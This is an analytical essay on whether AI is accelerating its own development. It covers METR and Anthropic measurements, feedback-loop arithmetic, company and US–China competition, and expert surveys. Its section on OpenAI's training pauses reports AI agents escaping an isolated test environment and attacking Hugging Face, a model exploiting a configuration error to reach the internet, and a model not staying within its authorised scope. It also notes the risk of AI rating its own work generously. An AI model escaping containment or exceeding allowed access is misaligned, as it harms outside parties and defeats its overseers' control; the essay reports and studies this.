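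People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were far weaker than those of 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure at Anthropic.

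Even if every respondent had been right, total research effort would have risen less than fourfold, because research takes more than people's work. One study attributes about a third of the cost of training AI models to researchers' salaries. If the fourfold gain applied only to that third and the other inputs stayed the same, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per point would then be 3%, and loop strength would be 0.19.

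The 9% could also understate the current gain per point, because it is an average over 16 points. If all of the gain had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point and loop strength would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be rising. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Their paper also describes a method that does not depend on polls. A company can get more AI labour by using a better model or by running more copies of the one it has. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies. The effect on research then depends on the share of the company's research budget spent on running AI models. If that share were 10%, the gain per point would be 1.5–3% and loop strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Even if one point were worth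 30% more copies, the share would have to be above half for the loop to reach its critical value.

This method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly among staff, experiments and AI labour. The 15–30% figure also combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and no company has published what share of its budget it spends on running AI for research. The result is still a useful warning, because it shows that two reasonable methods, applied to the same model of the feedback loop, can give answers that differ by a factor of three or more.

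### Tests of AI on research tasks

Anthropic gives every new model the same research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

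The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Comparing models is more informative because each started from the same code. The comparison shows very rapid progress at a kind of work that suits AI well because the goal is fixed and a program can check every attempt within minutes.

AI does worse when the task is harder to define. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also cite a 2026 study in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to investigate and in carrying out the work.

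In April 2026 Anthropic published a more successful attempt. Its AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the performance of the weak model alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

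Choosing the problem may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic tested one aspect of this using real sessions in which its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

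These 129 cases favour the AI, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with that record could give a valuable second opinion, but a laboratory that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks like these may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose measuring automation inside the companies, for example by tracking changes in the share of research spending that goes to capital.

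### What companies report, and why output can mislead

Anthropic publishes more about its own automation than its rivals do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by the middle of 2026.

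Anthropic's newest measure is the R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work was at the second-highest level, where people only oversee the AI. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

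To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task and a separate copy then rated the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If newer models rate their own contributions more generously, the index will rise even if nothing else changes.

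All these measures can rise much faster than progress does. One reason is that people take on less valuable work when labour is cheap. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened without AI, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour.

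Another reason is that the slowest step limits the whole process. Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Employees also came up with many more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast but then waits for a review, or for available chips, may finish a project only slightly sooner.

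### Whether progress has actually sped up

The best evidence on Anthropic's overall pace comes from an outside organization, METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

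METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the increase in pace since October 2025 at a factor of 1.9, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

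That interval does not include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

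In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He finds this much harder to believe when he includes recent unreleased models. By his account, Anthropic had estimated six weeks before METR's report that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, and later put it at about 1.7 times.

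METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025, but it is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training runs faster than before. The gain from AI still comes largely from people using it as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

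If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, because if 44% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes about 1.7 times as fast. But the employees may have overestimated the benefit, as the developers in the 2025 trial did.

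The 12-fold figure is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If accurate, this could change the answer to Cunningham and colleagues' question. If the new model scores eight points more than Mythos 5, a doubling of productivity implies a loop strength of 0.56, the same as before. If it scores only four points more, the loop strength is 1.1. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and are open to the same objections as the fourfold estimate.

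METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress from continuing to speed up. This is one of its most important findings for the feedback argument, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

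Anthropic and METR interpret some of the data differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is a stated level of acceleration, so crossing it would not by itself mean that loop strength had passed 1.

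### What the capability trends can and cannot show

METR's time horizon, the other widely used measure of progress, also suggests acceleration. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that.

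These three models alone do not show acceleration, since the time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Recent models have also become too capable for the test. Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Either a further acceleration or a slowdown after that model would be hard to detect.

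Better measurements of the trend would help, but they would not settle whether loop strength has passed 1. Suppose that staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at the same rates as before. If loop strength is constant and below 1, Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1 / (1 − loop strength).

A loop strength of 0.5 would therefore double the pace of progress, which would then stay at that level. The 0.56 in their calculation would make progress about 2.3 times as fast, close to what METR found at Anthropic. This agreement supports the calculation only weakly, because the effect takes time to build up and may not have reached its full size at Anthropic yet. A loop strength above 1 could also have doubled the pace by October 2026, but the pace would then rise much further.

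Outside inputs have changed too. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at the same time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly a company can shift computing power towards AI labour. Some of the recent acceleration could come from this one-off shift. If so, that part should fade once companies have moved as much computing power as is useful.

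Burtsev argues that the slope of a benchmark trend cannot identify a threshold crossing. To identify one, researchers would need to estimate, over several generations of models, how much each improvement helps the next round of research and how quickly that research gets harder. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

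AI companies already have much of the data needed to measure the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research budgets are divided among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply to METR's report. He accepts many of its conclusions and promises that the company will produce its own analysis. But he defends the redactions, saying that explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

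## How AI companies and governments have competed since 2024

If rivalry drives AI development, developers should match each other's effort, become less careful as they hurry, and adopt each other's improvements, and one of them should eventually pull ahead. But a leader would struggle to pull ahead if its improvements spread easily to rivals, so the record is unlikely to support all four predictions.

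### Spending and releases

Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July 2026, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE.

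Richardson's equations would predict two companies raising their budgets in the same month, but this would also happen if both had seen the same rise in demand. Smith makes this objection to Richardson's own test. Demand did rise. Clubic reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth. A company in that position would buy more chips even if it had no competitors.

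But the spending is far larger than the leading AI developers' revenue. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Together these are about a seventh of the $725 billion. The comparison is rough, since data centres last for years and have other uses, but it means companies are betting on revenue they don't have yet.

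It is hard to say how much of this bet comes from rivalry, because some of the revenue each company expects would otherwise go to a competitor. The most useful evidence would be a company that raised its budget after a rival's release while its own sales stayed the same, but the aggregate figures can't show this.

A commercial race also has less to slow it than Richardson's arms race, in which weapons are purely a cost. A successful AI model earns money and attracts investors, who fund the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards a stock-market listing, and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster, while the heads of both companies were calling for the industry to slow down.

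Releases have come close together too. In September 2026, according to 9to5Mac, AFP and Reuters, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Preparing a large model takes months, so one released two days after a rival's can hardly have been developed in response, although a company can time an announcement to compete with a rival's. A company that learns to finish models faster will also release them more often, whether or not it has rivals.

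### Did caution give way to speed?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest case of a company choosing speed over caution. It resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

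Later in the year, however, the leading companies held back several times.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Conditional on rivals? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run | No | The largest run restarts on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No | Training resumes on 1 October, after 11 days |
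| September | Anthropic promises outside evaluators employee-like access | No | OpenAI makes the same promise, but access falls short at both |
| September | Amodei proposes shared limits on the pace of progress | Yes | In November he asks Congress for a legal speed limit |
| November | Anthropic delays its next large training run by at least six weeks | No | Anthropic plans to start in January |

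Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a loss of control. In July about 1,200 of its agents escaped the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident as one reason for the August pause. The other was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. The announcement does not say the pause depends on what competitors do.

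The pause was partial, as smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some of the burden is permanent, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within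 its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition keeps anyone from stopping. They are weaker evidence that a company will stop before something goes wrong. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever its competitors are doing.

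Anthropic's November delay is better evidence. The February policy would have let Anthropic go ahead, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to protect its models against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. It also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in the month when Anthropic had planned to start training.

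Han and colleagues' model suggests that developers who think the end of the race is close will become less careful. Amodei responded in the opposite way, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He is only one chief executive, but his example supports the objection that alarm can make a laboratory more careful.

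### Control rods and waiting periods

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days and to give a qualified agency the power to extend the wait. He compares this rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is slightly off because a control rod lowers the multiplication factor, whereas a waiting period only lengthens the generation time. If loop strength were above 1, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. For example, a 14-day wait would lengthen a six-month generation time by about 8%, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by about 50%. The wait would lower loop strength only if people used it to discover a reason to restrict what the model could do in research, and then did so.

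### Slowing down together

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't depend on anyone else.

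OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's alternative would let the feedback loop continue inside each company. Employees also put pressure on the companies with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but it was not binding.

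The second step may break American antitrust law, because a court could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a restriction of output or innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some forms of coordination will need government support. The lack of a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

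The first step has gone further, though not as far as the companies promised. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access but redacted much of their evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. This is a problem for the whole plan. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold back only if they can see what the others are doing, but the companies' fear of rivals gives them a reason to show less.

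Amodei hopes more broadly that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". His best example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. This mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's quick promise about evaluators fits it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so it encourages others to copy both races. He adds that a company could set a good example while in second place.

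Other critics think the proposal serves the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is currently winning. They have a point, because a rule that slows everyone can preserve the leader's position. A leader's support for such a rule is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to give anything up. Anthropic does give something up by delaying its own training run while Google keeps releasing models, so the delay deserves more weight than either essay.

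A full pause still depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, only slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. No company has built a lasting lead on this measure. The September 2026 commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* predicted that other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but by 18 November Google was claiming first place on a widely used index of coding agents.

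Leads would probably be this short if each company's discoveries soon reached the others, but they could also be this short without any spillovers. If three companies learned nothing from one another, improved at the same speed, and each released a model every 21 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced, the lead would change every seven weeks, or about 17 times in the period Epoch counted. Companies that buy the same chips, hire from the same universities and read the same academic papers might well improve at similar speeds.

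A better test would check whether followers speed up when they gain access to a leader's research or models, and slow down when they lose it. If they do, they are probably learning from the leader. One way to learn from a leader is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Amodei wants stronger measures against unauthorised distillation, so at least one leading company thinks others gain useful knowledge this way. How much it speeds up followers is unknown.

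Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another channel, but they are behind the best closed models. In late September 2026, Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which VentureBeat called the top open-weight model, scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. That gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into months, but the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

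In Burtsev's network model, a follower that only copies does not strengthen the group's loop. Chinese developers that release their models openly also give American researchers something to study. This link raises the group's loop strength if the Americans learn much from models that are months behind. Otherwise, it only lets them track the followers' progress.

The lead in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, as in Gan's model. Public indexes cover mostly released models, so if companies follow Musk's suggestion and keep their best systems to themselves, the published gap could stay small while the real one widens.

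### The United States and China

Governments describe AI as a race more freely than companies do. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes both and compares their statements with the model by Roussel and colleagues. If the winner really takes everything, two states would agree to pause under the narrowest range of conditions. Both men may be exaggerating, but a rival government that believes them has more reason to hurry.

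The US government has put most of its effort into slowing China down. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its export controls that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

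Domestic pressure was a motive as well as China's progress. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the pressure on the department after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. US policy has both tightened and loosened. The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip export controls published in January 2025 but never enforced, and Washington still allows some sales of H200 chips to China under licence.

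China responded by threatening countermeasures. It has already used exports of critical minerals as leverage in the trade dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Each side's restrictions therefore provoke the other's, as in the action and reaction Richardson described, except that the two governments are withholding supplies instead of building weapons. The controls may slow Chinese research at first, but if China responds by doing more research of its own, it could eventually become harder to stay ahead of, as in Gan's model.

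Amodei's plan depends on these controls. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) because a large lead gives them room to slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing country agrees to stop when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers. That reaction is a drawback of the controls for anyone who hopes for a joint pause.

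Observers disagree about the size of the American lead over China in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China could advance the frontier by itself. These views are compatible, because a country can follow quickly and still be slow to make advances when it has no one to follow.

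### Talking while competing

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on what to call the technology, so the White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments promised a further exchange in or by November.

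Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule, and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this agreement.

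None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, which would be useful even in an all-out race. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

A limit on speed would also need inspection. Amodei takes the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, as a model for a limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside might do better, but the companies are reluctant to give full access even to evaluators they have invited.

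### Is it an arms race?

Karpf describes the competition as a race "to win market share and attract investor cash". On this view, the military language is misleading because AI companies sell to the public, and their customers benefit when the products improve. In an arms race, states are the only buyers, and one side's gain in security is usually the other's loss.

Governments and AI companies have done several things that would be very strange in an arms race. The United States licenses the sale of powerful chips to its rival, China. Chinese companies let anyone, Americans included, download their best models. Google has invested in Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

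The competition also has a military side. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. American export controls make sense only if a Chinese lead would be dangerous, not just bad for business. The term "arms race," in its broad sense, fits the controls and countermeasures well. It fits the companies' spending only to the extent that this spending responds to rivals, and nobody has measured how much of it does.

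Whether one calls this competition an arms race affects what one expects to happen next. Governments can keep an arms race going for decades without earning anything from it. AI companies pay for most AI development out of revenue and investors' money, so a run of disappointing sales could slow development even if the US and China remained as hostile as ever, and strong sales could speed it up even if relations improved.

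## Expert surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. About 15% of the people contacted took part, and 299 of the participants answered the question about an explosion.

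Respondents considered an argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Under this argument, the feedback could speed up progress by "more than an order of magnitude" (over tenfold) in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

The median answer was "about even" (41–60%), as in 2016 and 2022, but answers varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full distribution for the 2016 survey.

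| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The top three bands add up to 50% of respondents. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a 2023 figure of 53%, a change too small to mean much in samples of this size. It describes these respondents as thinking an explosion at least 50% likely, but the lowest of the three bands starts at 41%.

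The answers provide little evidence about the threshold. If outside inputs kept growing as before, a constant loop strength of 0.9 would eventually make progress ten times as fast without crossing the threshold. A loop strength of 1.01 would cross it but could take much longer than five years to produce the same speedup.

AI Impacts asked other respondents related questions about what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher thought technological progress was unlikely to be dramatically faster two years after that point (a 20% chance) but likely to be dramatically faster after 30 years (80%).

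Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI 14 years sooner without becoming noticeably more confident in the feedback argument. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of reaching that level by 2061, and in 2023 by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2042 in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its account of the 1,580 responses doesn't include a result for the explosion question.

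The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the date given for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

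### What researchers say about automating their own work

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had previously worked at one, and nine academics. The study's definition of an intelligence explosion includes a threshold past which the process sustains itself and no longer needs people.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more independently, and finally does research. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. People inside the companies know more about the latest systems, but they also have financial and professional reasons to believe in them, so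 the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had written about the subject or were recruited through personal contacts, so the figures are a poor estimate of opinion in the field as a whole. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, especially about rivalry. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI capable of research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Participants argued in 12 interviews that releasing such a system would help competitors, and in ten that companies would have to release it because they need revenue and investors. One startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Competition could therefore either weaken or strengthen spillovers between developers.

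In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 put competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years. This judgement is about harm, so someone could share it and still believe that rivalry does not affect the strength of the feedback loop.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 26% said that recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a process that could continue with reduced human intervention. People can disagree about how much reduction counts, so two respondents with the same view of current AI could give very different answers.

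### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the closest thing to a joint expert statement. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and several economists and policy researchers. They agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and urge governments to prepare, but they give no probability. They think the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for such an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

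Their main quantitative evidence concerns the return to research, which they call *r* (λ/β in the Jones-type model). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above the critical value, but the uncertainty is large, and two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1.

Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They average the estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

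A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. The estimate may attribute to researchers progress that came from growth in computing power over the same period, a problem Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β would lengthen the 17 months only to about 23. A lower ratio would matter much more, since an *r* below 1 would mean no self-sustaining acceleration.

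They also say *r* could be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and because they suspect, like Tadepalli, that greater numbers may not make up for lower ability. The paper is therefore good evidence that well-informed people with different interests take the possibility seriously. It adds less evidence about the strength of the loop, because it relies on many of the same uncertain measurements as everyone else.

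### Forecasts two decades apart

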